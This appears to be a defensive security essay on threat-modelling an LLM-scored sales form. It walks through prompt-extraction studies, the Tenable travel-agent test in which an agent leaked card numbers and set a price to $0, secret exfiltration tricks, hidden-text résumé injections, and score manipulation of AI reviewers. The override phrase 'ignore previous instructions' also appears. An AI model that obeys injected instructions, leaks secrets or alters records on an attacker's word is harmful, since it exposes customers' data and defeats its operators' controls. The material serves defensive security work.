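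Their controlled test is more informative because they wrote the prompts themselves. It covered GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, and measured how close the recovered text was in meaning to the real prompt, with 1 for an exact match. The average was 0.719 with no defence and 0.676 when the prompt included a general instruction not to reveal it. Describing known extraction techniques in the prompt lowered the average to 0.587. Claude Opus 4.5 scored slightly higher with the general instruction (0.616) than with no defence (0.600). Two texts on the same subject can score well above zero without any leak, so the scores can't be read as the share of the prompt recovered. They do suggest that "do not reveal these instructions" gives very little protection.

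### Whether hidden scoring criteria slow down gaming

There is a reasonable case for keeping scoring criteria private. *Strategic Classification* (2015) notes that organisations, particularly in credit scoring, often keep such rules secret because they fear gaming. Gaming means adapting to a rule to gain an unintended advantage without breaking it. For example, a visitor who knows that a purchase date raises the lead score can write "by March" with no deadline in mind. According to *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), attackers who have the evaluation prompt and scoring rules of a model that grades text can optimise their text directly, while others must rely on indirect cues such as the scores they get back.

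Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, tried to measure how much a stolen prompt helps an attacker. Their prompt injections against GPT-4o, an older model, succeeded 13.33% of the time without an extracted prompt and 76.67% of the time with the prompt their best extraction method recovered. But the two attacks used different wording. A weaker extraction method, which recovered less than 1% of the prompt's key terms, still raised the success rate to 40.67%. Much of the increase therefore probably came from the new wording, or from adding any text that looked like a prompt.

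Other results from Li and colleagues suggest that a prompt can stay at least partly private. A standard extraction attack recovered less as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000, and even less when the attacker could see only the final answer.

Theoretical work on scoring rules gives less support to secrecy. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) note that people try to learn a hidden rule and game it anyway. They define the "price of opacity" as the prediction error of a hidden rule minus that of a published one, both designed with gaming in mind, and give a condition under which this price is positive, so that publishing is the better policy. One explanation is that a designer can predict how people will respond to a published rule more easily than how they will respond to their own guesses about a hidden one.

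*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies repeated decisions in which people guess the current rule from a weighted average of past ones. In some cases, hiding the rule multiplies the bound on the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ, a number below 1, sets the weights in the average. With γ at 0.9, the bound is ten times as high. The bound is a worst case, so actual mistakes may increase by much less. Both papers also study people who adjust their features to suit a rule, which is quite different from an attacker giving a model instructions.

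Keeping the sales form's scoring criteria secret probably delays gaming a little. It may stop casual visitors from copying a checklist, and it hides details that are hard to guess, such as extra points for one industry. But attackers can guess the main criteria and look for clues to the rest in the replies. The company can easily leave the criteria off its website, and it can revise them if it sees gaming. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) describes a firm responding this way, by collecting new data and updating its rule. The company shouldn't attach something valuable to the score, such as an automatic discount, on the assumption that nobody knows how to raise it.

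### Keeping keys out of the context

Anything in the model's context can appear in its output, which includes the reply, the summary and the inputs to every tool request, such as the body of an email. Telling the model to keep something private makes disclosure less likely but can't rule it out.

Filtering the output is unreliable too. nccdavid considers a server that censors any response containing the secret. The attacker can ask the model to give the secret one letter at a time or in a standard encoding, and the filter will find no match.

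Even an output with only two possible values can reveal a key. Suppose the company replaces the model's written replies with two fixed emails, one for scores of 70 or more and one for lower scores. An attacker who can make the score depend on the key then gets one yes-or-no answer per submission, as with the joke-rating service. A 16-character key made of digits and upper- and lower-case letters has 62¹⁶ possible values. Since log₂(62¹⁶) is about 95.3, 96 correct answers are enough to identify it. That is less than a tenth of the form's monthly submissions. A real attack would need more submissions because models make mistakes, but keys are short enough to be worth the effort.

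The model doesn't need the key, because the server program runs the CRM search and can add the key when it logs in. In the sales form, the developer should move the key from the prompt to the server's protected settings. The company should also cancel the old key and issue a new one, because the old one may be in saved contexts, logs or replies already sent.

Error messages can bring a key back into the context. If a CRM login fails and the error message quotes the login request, a server that returns raw errors as tool results will add the key to the context. The server should give the model a short fixed message instead, such as "search unavailable".

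### Limiting the records the model can see

Moving the key protects it, but the model can still use it to request any search the server allows. nccdavid recommends denying a model access to anything an attacker shouldn't have. The sales form's unrestricted CRM search breaks this rule, because an attacker can use injected text to make the model bring other customers' records into the context. Restricting outbound destinations makes those records harder to steal, but keeping them out of the context prevents them from leaking from it at all.

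To score one enquiry, the company mainly needs to know whether it has dealt with the firm before. The server can look this up before it calls the model, so the model needs no search tool.

The visitor supplies the email address used in the lookup, so a match doesn't prove who sent the enquiry. Anyone can type the office manager's address into the form. If the server matches only the part after the @ sign, a visitor with a free webmail address will match every earlier enquirer who used the same provider. The server should therefore exclude webmail providers from this matching and return something small, such as "earlier contact: yes, last in May". Names, notes and old messages can stay in the CRM.

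Even the fact that a firm has been in contact before can leak. Someone could enter a rival firm's website and email address, then use the message to ask for the reply to be sent to a different address. If the model's email tool still accepts any recipient, a reply that starts "Good to hear from your firm again" would reveal that the rival has been in contact with the company. The earlier contact may affect the score, but the part of the system that writes the reply shouldn't receive it.

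Limiting the records the model can read is useful even if nobody attacks the form. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (2026), the Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes tested three agents on 12 realistic tasks, including customer support, with no attacker involved. They looked for problems such as using more data than a task required or sharing information without regard to who would receive it. None of the agents completed all 12 tasks correctly and safely. So an honest enquiry could also expose another customer's details if the model has access to them.

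### The travel agent that leaked cards and gave away a trip

In a test by the security company Tenable, a single system let researchers both read and change information it should have protected. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a travel-booking agent its researchers built with Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for making AI agents without writing code. They gave the agent a file of invented customers and card numbers, and tools to create, fetch and update reservations. According to Ynetnews' *Free flights, leaking credit card data*, the agent's instructions strictly required it to verify a customer's identity before disclosing or changing anything.

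When the researchers asked the agent which tools it had, it refused to say. They then worded the request as if it were part of the agent's instructions and got a full list with descriptions. Tool permissions can be public if the server enforces them properly, so the leak wasn't serious in itself. But this server didn't enforce them properly, and the researchers learned from the list what to try next.

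Tenable exposed other customers' data by asking the agent for reservations 23 to 25, without any special wording. Tenable had chosen a tool called "get item" over one called "get items" so that a customer could see only one reservation at a time. But that limit applied to each use of the tool, and the agent could use it repeatedly, so it fetched all three reservations and returned the card details for each.

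This is an old flaw called broken object-level authorisation. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems, explains that it occurs when an application accepts a record's identifier and returns the record without checking that the person asking is allowed to see it. In Tenable's agent, the identity check existed only as an instruction to the model. The server should have taken the customer's identity from a login and refused to return anyone else's reservation. It could also have withheld the card numbers, because a trip summary doesn't need them. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* recommends isolating or masking such fields.

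The unauthorized change was made through the update tool. Customers needed this tool to change their travel dates or the number of guests, but it could write to every field in the reservation, including the price. The researchers told the agent to change the price from $1,000 to $0, and it did. The price could not be kept secret because customers have to be able to read it. Tenable recommends limiting write access to the fields a task requires. The server could also recalculate the price from the company's price list after each update, so that nothing a customer types can set it.

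Tenable built the agent and chose its permissions, so the test doesn't measure how common these flaws are in real agents. It does show that each failure needs its own fix. Customers could still have made their own trips free if the agent had checked logins properly, and locking the price field would not have stopped them from reading other people's card numbers. The sales form's connection to the CRM therefore needs limits on both reading and writing. It should return only the date of any earlier contact, and it should be able to add a new enquiry with its score and summary but not edit existing records, templates or routing rules.

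## Choosing which attacker goals are realistic

The sales form has eleven inputs that an attacker can influence and eight assets that an attacker might read or change. Counting reading and changing separately, that makes 176 combinations (11 × 8 × 2), too many to defend and test one by one. Most are duplicates because, in the first version of the system, one model call reads every field, so an instruction in the company field can do whatever it could do in the message. The team can write one goal for the message and note that the same attack would work through the other fields. It then has to decide which goals to work on.

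### Writing a goal that someone can test

A usable goal has the form "a submitter with this control causes this effect on this asset by this path". The control comes from the table of inputs, the asset from the table of assets, and the path from the data-flow diagram.

"The attacker hacks the model" has none of these parts. Nobody can test it, and two people who agree with it may be picturing different attacks. A more useful entry is:

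> A submitter with full control of the message reads other customers' records by getting the model to search the CRM and email the results to an address the submitter owns.

A tester can add a fake customer record to a copy of the CRM and check whether it arrives at a test address. A developer can see which steps to remove.

The lead score needs more care because visitors are supposed to influence it by describing what they need. For the same reason, it isn't in the table of assets. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of prompt injection attacks, describes each case by the task the user authorised and the behaviour the attacker injected. Here, the authorised task is to score an enquiry on the buyer's need and timing, and the injected behaviour is to score it on something else. The asset at risk is a salesperson's time. The attacker is a submitter with full control of the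 message, whose goal is to get a sales call for a worthless enquiry by adding text that raises its score to 70 or more. A tester can check whether this works by submitting the same enquiry with and without the added text.

The third goal is to send text of the attacker's choice to a stranger. A submitter who fully controls the message and the email address can do this by entering the stranger's address in the form and getting the model to repeat the text in its reply.

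### The path, gain and cost tests

A goal passes the path test if every step from an attacker-influenced input to the intended effect exists in the system. Stealing customer records takes five steps: the message enters the context, the model requests a CRM search, the server adds the results to the context, the model requests an email, and the server sends it to whatever address the model gave. The first version of the sales form allows all five. The test doesn't depend on how likely the model is to follow the message, because we assume that it may.

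The gain test identifies who would be better off if an attack succeeded. A submitter can easily lower their own score, for example, but nobody gains from that unless the submitter is impersonating a real buyer.

The cost test compares the gain with what the attempt costs in time, money and risk of exposure. An attacker who thinks this way will try if

p × G > C + q × H,

where p is the chance of success, G the value of succeeding, C the time and money spent, q the chance of exposure and H the harm that exposure would do to the attacker. Suppose a thief could sell the customer list for $2,000 and has a 30% chance of getting it. The expected gain is $600. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks, with prices from about $150 a month. Add five hours of work at $30 an hour and the attempt costs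 $300, so it is worth making if exposure is unlikely. With a 1% chance of success, the expected gain is only $20.

Real attackers don't know p in advance, and pranksters aren't after money. Still, Google, which published a study of injections on the public web in 2026, also says attackers tend to weigh costs against benefits. It expects costs to fall as attackers automate their work with AI agents, so a goal that fails this test today may pass it next year.

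The path test deserves more weight than the gain and cost tests. The team can check whether the company's own software gives an attacker a path, and can change that software, but it can only guess at the attacker's gain and cost. A goal that fails the path test can be removed from the list, while one that fails only on gain or cost should be ranked lower.

### Who would try

The most common attackers are probably sales prospects who want a quicker call. A higher score gets them one, and adding a sentence to try to raise it takes almost no effort. But they have to give real contact details to receive the call, and a salesperson who opens the original message will see what they wrote. They therefore have more reason to invent a deadline than to give the model an obvious order. Job applicants who hide instructions in a résumé take a similar risk.

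Spammers want the company's mail server to deliver their text, since recipients and spam filters are more likely to trust email from a real business. They work in bulk and don't much care whether any particular form works. They have already abused Zendesk support forms to send unwanted email.

Data thieves want the data in the CRM, and they can submit under a false name. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint has seen tools and services for indirect prompt injection advertised on closed criminal forums. These advertisements suggest that a thief may soon need little knowledge of language models, though they don't prove that the tools work.

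Competitors could also use a customer list, or they could waste the sales team's time with fake enquiries. Being caught would harm a competitor much more than it would harm an anonymous thief, so I expect competitors to be more tempted to send fake enquiries than to steal the list.

Pranksters want something funny to post, and they can use the emailed reply. Security researchers want a finding to publish or a reward for reporting it. They rarely mean harm, but data thieves can learn from a published finding that an attack path exists, without having to look for it themselves.

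### What attackers do on the public web

Form submissions are private, so researchers have mostly counted injections on public web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025, added results from two search engines for internet-connected devices, and confirmed 15,387 injections. Some injections have more than one purpose, so the counts below overlap.

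| Purpose of the injected text | Injections | Closest equivalent for the sales form |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 | Spoiling summaries |
| Stop AI systems from reusing content | 4,093 | None |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI bot | 3,096 | None |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | Pranks |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | Raising a score |
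| Extract a system prompt or secrets | 13 | Stealing data |

Disruption is common, while attempted theft accounts for fewer than one injection in a thousand. But the theft attempts were aimed mainly at customer-support agents, which often have access to user data. The sales form is more like those agents than like the web crawlers that most other injections target.

The two defensive rows matter for enrichment because an honest visitor's company website may contain text meant to expose or repel AI bots, which could spoil the visitor's summary even though nobody is attacking the form. This should be rare, since the researchers found injections on only about 8 in every million pages of the main web archive. If visitors named pages at random, a form with 1,000 submissions a month would fetch a page with an injection about once every ten years. The true rate is higher because the search missed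 some injections, but submitters who deliberately choose such a page are a greater concern.

The search was also biased towards explicit instructions. It looked for 3,963 phrases like "ignore previous instructions", so it is unsurprising that 99% of the results directly order the model to change its task. It would never have matched an invented purchase date, so the study can't show how often people game scores by giving a model false facts, which is probably what eager prospects do most.

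Google scanned for similar phrases, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false matches. It found mostly pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and text meant to guide or deter AI systems. The few attempts at data theft were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts, so the increase may be from a very small base.

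*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports a somewhat different mix, in which the most common aims were irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 rates severity by the harm a successful attack could do, so it classes data destruction as critical. One of its examples is a web page with a hidden instruction to delete the reader's database. Data destruction fails the path test for the sales form because the model can only search the CRM and send email.

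The moderation attacks are closer to score gaming, because the attackers wanted a favourable verdict from an automated judge. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 injection attempts, all meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes scripts, found in March 2026 on the company's own hosting service, that were written to sway its AI detection system. Neither case shows that the attack worked, and Unit 42 knows of no confirmed success against an ad-checking system in real use.

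Researchers' demonstrations, such as ForcedLeak, are more alarming. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. A demonstration is good evidence for the path test because it proves that an attack can work on a real product. It is weak evidence about gain or cost because researchers, unlike criminals, are rewarded for publishing. Observed attacks, even failed ones, are better evidence for those two tests.

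Incident databases do not always make this distinction clear. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, covers flaws that Capsule Security found in Microsoft and Salesforce agents, both reachable through public forms. An AI-generated explanation in the entry classes the flaws as an incident because they "were exploited in practice", but the entry names no attacker other than the researchers. A team that counts such entries will overestimate how often attackers try to steal data. Using the 13 theft attempts on web pages as an estimate for forms would lead to an underestimate, because a thief who targets one company's form leaves nothing on a public page.

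### Ranking the goals by expected loss

A simple way to rank the remaining goals is to multiply the expected number of attempts a month by the chance that each succeeds and the loss from each success. Every figure in this table is an assumption about the first version of the sales form. For theft and spam, an attempt means a whole campaign, which may involve many submissions.

| Goal | Attempts a month | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected monthly loss |
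|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal customer records in bulk | 0.02 | 30% | $500,000 | $3,000 |
| Send chosen text to strangers | 0.05 | 50% | $20,000 | $500 |
| Get a sales call for a worthless enquiry | 10 | 50% | $30 | $150 |

Score gaming happens most often and comes last. Theft comes first even though the company expects only one attempt in about four years.

Theft costs 20 times as much as score gaming in this table. If only one theft figure is wrong, it would have to be 20 times too high to close that gap, for instance if a theft cost $25,000 instead of $500,000. But the three theft figures are multiplied together, so the gap also disappears if each is about 2.7 times too high, and nobody can estimate the behaviour of unknown thieves that accurately.

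Now suppose the company replaces the model's CRM search with a fixed lookup and stops the model from choosing recipients. If that cuts the chance that a theft attempt succeeds from 30% to 1%, the expected loss from theft falls to $100 a month, just below score gaming. This new order is unreliable, because if thieves try twice as often as assumed, the expected loss rises to $200 a month and theft again ranks above score gaming.

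The saving is a more reliable guide than the ranking. The change saves $2,900 a month, or about $35,000 a year. Even if the original estimate was ten times too high, the change would still save about $3,500 a year, which may cover a few days of a developer's time.

An average also doesn't show how losses are spread over time. Score gaming costs roughly the same every month. Theft costs nothing in most years, but with the original figures, the chance of at least one $500,000 loss within a year is about 7% (1 − 0.994^12). A company that couldn't survive such a loss should deal with theft first, even if the expected losses were equal.

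### Ruling a goal out

Teams can also go wrong by listing every imaginable harm. Zhang and colleagues list 14 categories of threat to LLM applications, including watermark removal, model theft and model drift. Copying all 14 into the sales form's threat model would make the three goals that matter hard to find. The list is more useful for checking for missed attack paths. For example, the program that copied high-scoring enquiries into the system prompt each week gave submitters a way to do something very similar to "live data poisoning", a category that sounds irrelevant to a company that doesn't train its own model.

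To rule out a goal, the team should write down which part of the path is missing and what change would restore it. Once the integration key is in the server's protected settings, the entry could read: "A submitter can't get the model to reveal the key, because the key never enters the context or any tool result. We should reopen this if a developer puts a key in the prompt, the server starts returning raw error messages to the model, or the model gets a tool that can read server settings." The entry covers only theft through the model. Ordinary server security still has to stop someone from breaking into the server and taking the key.

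The entry for data destruction would be similar. The sales form's model has no tool that deletes records or runs commands, and the team should reconsider this goal if anyone adds one.

A model that usually refuses injected instructions still leaves the attacker a path, so refusals aren't grounds for ruling out a goal. In the experiments for *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, models were asked to summarise web pages containing injections. When the pages were supplied as plain text, which is how form fields reach the model, the small models followed 8% of injections and every other group followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. Closed-source models followed only 0.6% on average across four page formats, but these included raw page code, where the surrounding markup can reveal that text is hidden. Even the lowest of these rates is enough for an attacker who keeps trying. Scoring an enquiry is a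 different task from summarising a page, but most of the injections were fixed text reused without adapting it to the model under test, so a determined attacker could do better.

An attacker may also have more than one path to the same goal. With the fixed lookup, the team can rule out bulk theft through the form's own model call, but the attacker's message is still in the CRM, where a salesperson's AI assistant with access to far more records may read it. That second path needs its own entry, with its own attempt rate and chance of success.

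## Manipulating the lead score

A visitor can try to raise their lead score by giving the model an order (instruction injection) or false facts (data injection).

The office manager scored 74 by writing that she needed to book meeting rooms across two offices by March. Suppose a freelance consultant with no office and no budget sends the same sentence to get free advice from a salesperson. His claim is false, but the model receives the same words, so it has no basis for scoring him differently unless his website contradicts the claim. A defence against injected instructions doesn't stop him, because his message contains none.

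### Why separating instructions from data does not stop a lie

According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), research on separating instructions from data aims for a model that can get information from untrusted content without that content changing the model's goals, permissions or tool policies.

Such a model would ignore an order to return 95, but a false deadline of "by March" would still raise the score as it does now, because scoring a lead requires the model to use what the visitor writes as information about them.

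*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the same limit in hiring. In one design, a separate model call reads each résumé and fills in fixed fields, such as years of experience, and a later step ranks the candidates. Applicants can't use their résumés to discredit rivals, because each call reads only one résumé. But the paper acknowledges that "malicious resumes can still boost their ranking". It also notes that, in a similar design, an applicant could get the same result with a particularly good-looking résumé.

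Separation is still useful because it limits an attacker to changing their own score, and *ResumeShield* (2026) bases its whole defence for résumé screening on it. The remaining problem is deciding how much weight to give a stranger's unsupported claims.

### Hidden text in real résumés

The best evidence about what submitters do comes from hiring, where applicants have an obvious motive and recruitment companies keep large archives. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés held by hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

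The search flagged 2,030 résumés for hidden injections, about 1% of the total. Data injection made up 90.5% of them in the matching product and 95.7% in the tracking systems. The most common kind was a hidden list of skills. Other applicants hid invented work experience, or pasted in the requirements from the job advertisement word for word. Only a small minority of the résumés contained instructions for the model, and most of those combined several techniques. None used the odd-looking, computer-generated strings that academic researchers tailor to a particular model.

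Zhang and colleagues describe four ways to hide text in a PDF. An applicant can:

- match the text colour to the background;
- shrink the text to about one point, too small to notice;
- place it outside the visible page or behind something else;
- put it in a layer that text-extraction software reads but a PDF viewer doesn't display.

All four need only ordinary editing software.

From late 2019 to the end of 2023, between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés in the tracking systems contained hidden injections. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The matching product's rate also fell, from about 1.5% to 1.0%, but its estimated number of injected résumés rose because far more people were applying. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the increase and that fear of detection caused the decline, but they didn't test either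 explanation.

The early cases are a reason to be cautious about the label "prompt injection". Few employers were using LLMs to read résumés in 2019, so applicants who hid skills then were presumably targeting keyword searches, and many may still be. This makes little difference to someone defending an LLM, since the model receives the hidden list whatever the applicant intended.

The 1% figure counts only text that a human reader can't see, so it excludes visible lies, such as an applicant claiming ten years of experience instead of five. The study also had no data on hiring decisions, so it can't show whether the hidden text got anyone an interview.

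### How well detectors find it

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors that look for mismatches between what a person sees and what software extracts. The first, which needs less computation, uses fixed rules to flag text smaller than four points, text nearly the same colour as the background, and areas of the page where text leaves almost no visible mark. An LLM then reads only the flagged excerpts and judges whether each is a manipulation attempt or a formatting accident. The second detector gives a vision model images of the pages along with the extracted text, and prompts it to find text that is missing from the images.

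The rule-based detector takes 1.35 seconds and costs 0.01 cents per résumé, while the image-based one takes about 25 seconds and costs 1.3 cents. From manual checks, the researchers estimate that 86.1% of the résumés flagged by the rule-based detector and 92.7% of those flagged by the image-based one contained hidden injections. They used the rule-based detector for the full count, and it flagged 2,030 résumés. If the 86.1% rate holds for all of them, about 1,750 contained hidden injections. The detectors also miss some injections, though a check of 100 résumés that neither had flagged found none.

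General-purpose prompt injection detectors did badly. The researchers tried three on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained confirmed injections.

| Detector | Share of injected résumés it caught | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7.0% | 58.3% |
| PromptGuard | 5.0% | 45.5% |
| DataSentinel | 87.0% | 0.9% |

DataSentinel caught 87% of the manipulated résumés, but only 0.9% of its flags were correct, so it must have flagged more than nine in ten of the honest résumés. The other two detectors look mainly for instructions, so they missed nearly everything. A hidden list of programming languages reads the same as a visible one, and only the formatting shows that the applicant concealed it.

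The method that worked on résumés won't work on the sales form's message field, which holds plain text with no font size or colour to inspect. It could help with the company website, where enrichment may pick up text that a browser doesn't display, and with attachments if the company ever accepts them.

### How much one sentence can help

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured the effect that the hireEZ data couldn't show. They gave a model a job advertisement for an IT support specialist and ten invented résumés, and asked it to rank them. Then they added one sentence to a résumé, without adding any qualifications, and asked again. The sentence was either descriptive, calling the candidate exceptionally well qualified, or instructive, telling the model to rank the candidate above everyone else whatever the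 résumé contained.

In some pools, all ten candidates had five years of experience. In others, half had ten years and half had five. Each cell in the table gives the average number of places gained, followed by the share of rounds in which the résumé moved up.

| Résumé with the added sentence | Model | Descriptive | Instructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal candidates | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 places, 86% | 4.1 places, 85% |
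| One of ten equal candidates | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 places, 7% | 2.4 places, 60% |
| Less experienced candidate in a mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 places, 41% | 6.5 places, 93% |
| Less experienced candidate in a mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 places, 7% | 2.6 places, 46% |

Praise mostly had no effect on GPT-4o-mini, but orders often worked. DeepSeek-V3.2 responded strongly to both. Testing only with praise would have made GPT-4o-mini look fairly safe.

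The benefit disappeared when many candidates added the same sentence. In pools of equal candidates, DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate approached zero once about eight of the ten résumés contained it. Only one candidate can be first, so the sentence gives no advantage when everyone uses it.

The sales form doesn't offer the same relief. Its model scores each enquiry separately against a fixed threshold of 70, so all visitors could pass. If 50 visitors each add a sentence that lifts their score past 70, the sales team has 50 extra calls to make. Visitors compete with each other only if the team calls the highest scorers first and runs out of time.

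### Orders, persuasion and better writing

DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini were far from the strongest models available by 2026. Tests of LLMs as reviewers of scientific papers cover a wider range of models, and the task is similar because the model reads a document whose author wants a high score.

Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, hid text in tiny white type on the last page of up to 200 papers and tried 15 kinds of manipulation on 13 models. The worst case was Mistral Small, a 22-billion-parameter open model, whose acceptance rate rose by 86 percentage points. GPT-5's didn't rise at all, and Claude Haiku 4.5's never rose by more than two points. Some of the papers were empty conference templates, so part of the damage to the weaker models was that they accepted papers with no scientific content.

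Unsupported praise sometimes lowered the score. A hidden claim that a workshop had unanimously endorsed the paper reduced the score GPT-5 gave it by about one point out of 35.

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested models released as late as May 2026. They altered a font so that the page showed harmless words, such as a copyright notice, while the stored characters spelled out an order to write only a positive review. They counted how many papers that scored below 8 out of 10 without the order scored higher with it. For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, the score rose for 9.5% of these papers, and under 2% reached 8. For Gemini 3 Flash it rose for 76%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the newest model in the test, was no more resistant. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, at least against a blunt order, but a recent release date is a poor guide to resistance.

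It matters less against good presentation. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) used a program that rewrote the abstract, discussion and similar parts of a paper, without hidden text or orders to the reviewer, and left the experiments, figures and results unchanged. The program showed each version to an AI reviewer and used the criticism to plan the next, for up to eight rounds. Across three models, scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point.

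In one case, the reviewer first complained that a paper used only two datasets. The program then described the datasets as "complementary data regimes", and the reviewer listed the phrase as a strength. The paper's score rose from 3 to 6 without any new evidence.

Both experiments tested GPT-5-mini. The hidden instruction used by Li and colleagues raised the model's score for 10% to 20% of the papers it had scored below 8, depending on the conference. Visible rewriting raised its score by at least one point for 58.4% of papers. The comparison is rough because the rewriting program had several attempts and the hidden instruction had one, but rewriting can still raise the scores given by a model that mostly resists hidden instructions.

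Repeated feedback mattered, since a single rewrite after one review gained only about 0.3 points. Substance also limited the gains, and papers with real gaps in their experiments tended to stop improving at about 5.0 to 5.5. Visitors to the sales form get less feedback than this program did, though a phone call does tell them that they passed 70. Showing them the score itself would help them much more and could also give attackers a way to extract data.

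Persuasion has smaller effects. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added persuasive sentences to wrong maths answers and had 14 older models mark them. The most effective technique was to suggest that the model had approved similar reasoning before. The largest increase in marks they report for one technique on one set of problems is 8%, and some techniques lowered GPT-4o's marks. Telling one of the models to ignore persuasion helped against only some techniques, and asking it to explain its reasoning tended to make the problem worse.

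Even an 8% increase would raise an enquiry's score from 65 to just over 70, which is enough to trigger a phone call it would not otherwise get.

### From résumés and papers to sales enquiries

The mechanism carries over well from résumés to other documents, because in all these cases an outsider writes the text, a model turns it into a judgement, and that judgement determines who gets scarce human attention.

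The rates carry over much less well. A job is worth more to an applicant than a quick call is to a sales prospect, who will usually get a reply anyway, which suggests fewer attempts on the sales form. But a prospect who exaggerates a deadline runs almost no risk, while an applicant who invents a degree may lose the job later. If 1% of the sales form's visitors tried to manipulate their score, that would be ten a month, the number assumed earlier in ranking the goals. That figure is plausible, but the résumé study doesn't confirm it.

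The reviewing studies also used long documents, which give an author pages to reframe, while a sales message has 2,000 characters. Hwang and colleagues caution against assuming that their results extend to hiring without a test, and the same caution applies to sales.

### What 500 false enquiries would cost

A prospect who exaggerates costs the company one wasted call. A competitor or a prankster could send false enquiries in bulk. Suppose a script sends 500, half of them score 70 or more, and a salesperson spends 20 minutes on each of those, looking up the firm, phoning it and writing a note. The loss is

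500 × 0.5 × 20 minutes = 5,000 minutes,

or about 83 hours. That is two working weeks for one person. At the $30 per wasted call assumed earlier, it comes to $7,500, compared with an expected $150 a month from individual prospects.

The delay to real buyers could cost more. If 200 of the usual 1,000 monthly enquiries score 70 or more, the flood increases the number of calls from 200 to 450, and more than half of them are worthless. The office manager might wait a week for a call that used to come the same afternoon, and buy from someone else.

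Eighty-three hours is probably near the top of the range, because it assumes that nobody notices the attack. A team that became suspicious after 30 fruitless calls would lose ten hours. But the attacker can make the attack harder to notice by using the names of real firms and having a language model vary the wording. Five hundred believable lies would be enough even if the scoring model worked correctly, however well it resisted instructions.

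### Letting ordinary code compute the score

The first improvement is to have the model extract a few facts in a fixed format and an ordinary program turn them into points, instead of asking the model for a score. Baxi and colleagues similarly recommend that hiring systems extract structured attributes supported by evidence, or verify them, and rely less on candidates' descriptions of themselves.

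For the sales form, the rules could look like this.

| Fact | Where it comes from | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Product the visitor needs, from a list of six | Message | 25 |
| Date for buying | Message | 15 |
| Team size | Menu | 10 |
| Working email address at the firm's own domain | A link that the visitor clicks in a fixed email | 15 |
| Firm listed under that same domain | An independent business directory | 35 |

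An instruction to award 95 points now has no effect on its own, because the model's output has no field for a score. The model might still follow it by reporting an urgent date and the most valuable product, but the attacker could have claimed those details directly. Scoring in code therefore limits instruction injection to what an attacker could achieve through data injection.

The program can also require the model to return the words that support each fact, and check that those words appear in the message. This catches a date that the model made up or was told to make up, but not a false date that the visitor wrote.

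The division of points limits how much a visitor can gain by lying. The score is S = U + V, where U is the total for unverified claims and V is the total for facts the company has checked. In this table U can't exceed 50, so a visitor needs at least 20 verified points to reach 70. If the consultant claims an urgent need and an enormous team, he gets only 50. If he also buys a domain and confirms an address there, he gets 65. To go further he needs a directory listing, which is possible for one firm but tedious for 500.

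A check is independent only if the visitor didn't write the source. The company website doesn't qualify because its owner can put anything on it. The directory qualifies if the program gives the 35 points only when the listed domain matches the domain of the confirmed email address. Otherwise anyone could get the points by typing in the name of a well-known firm.

Some facts have no independent source. For example, nobody outside the office manager's firm knows when it intends to buy, so the company can only keep the points for its stated timing low and let a salesperson ask.

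The company adopted an LLM partly to handle messages that no rule anticipated, and a five-row table reduces that ability. The company could let the model add up to five points for anything unusual, which keeps a little flexibility and limits the damage from clever writing to five points. Without such a limit, presentation regains the influence that Yang and colleagues measured.

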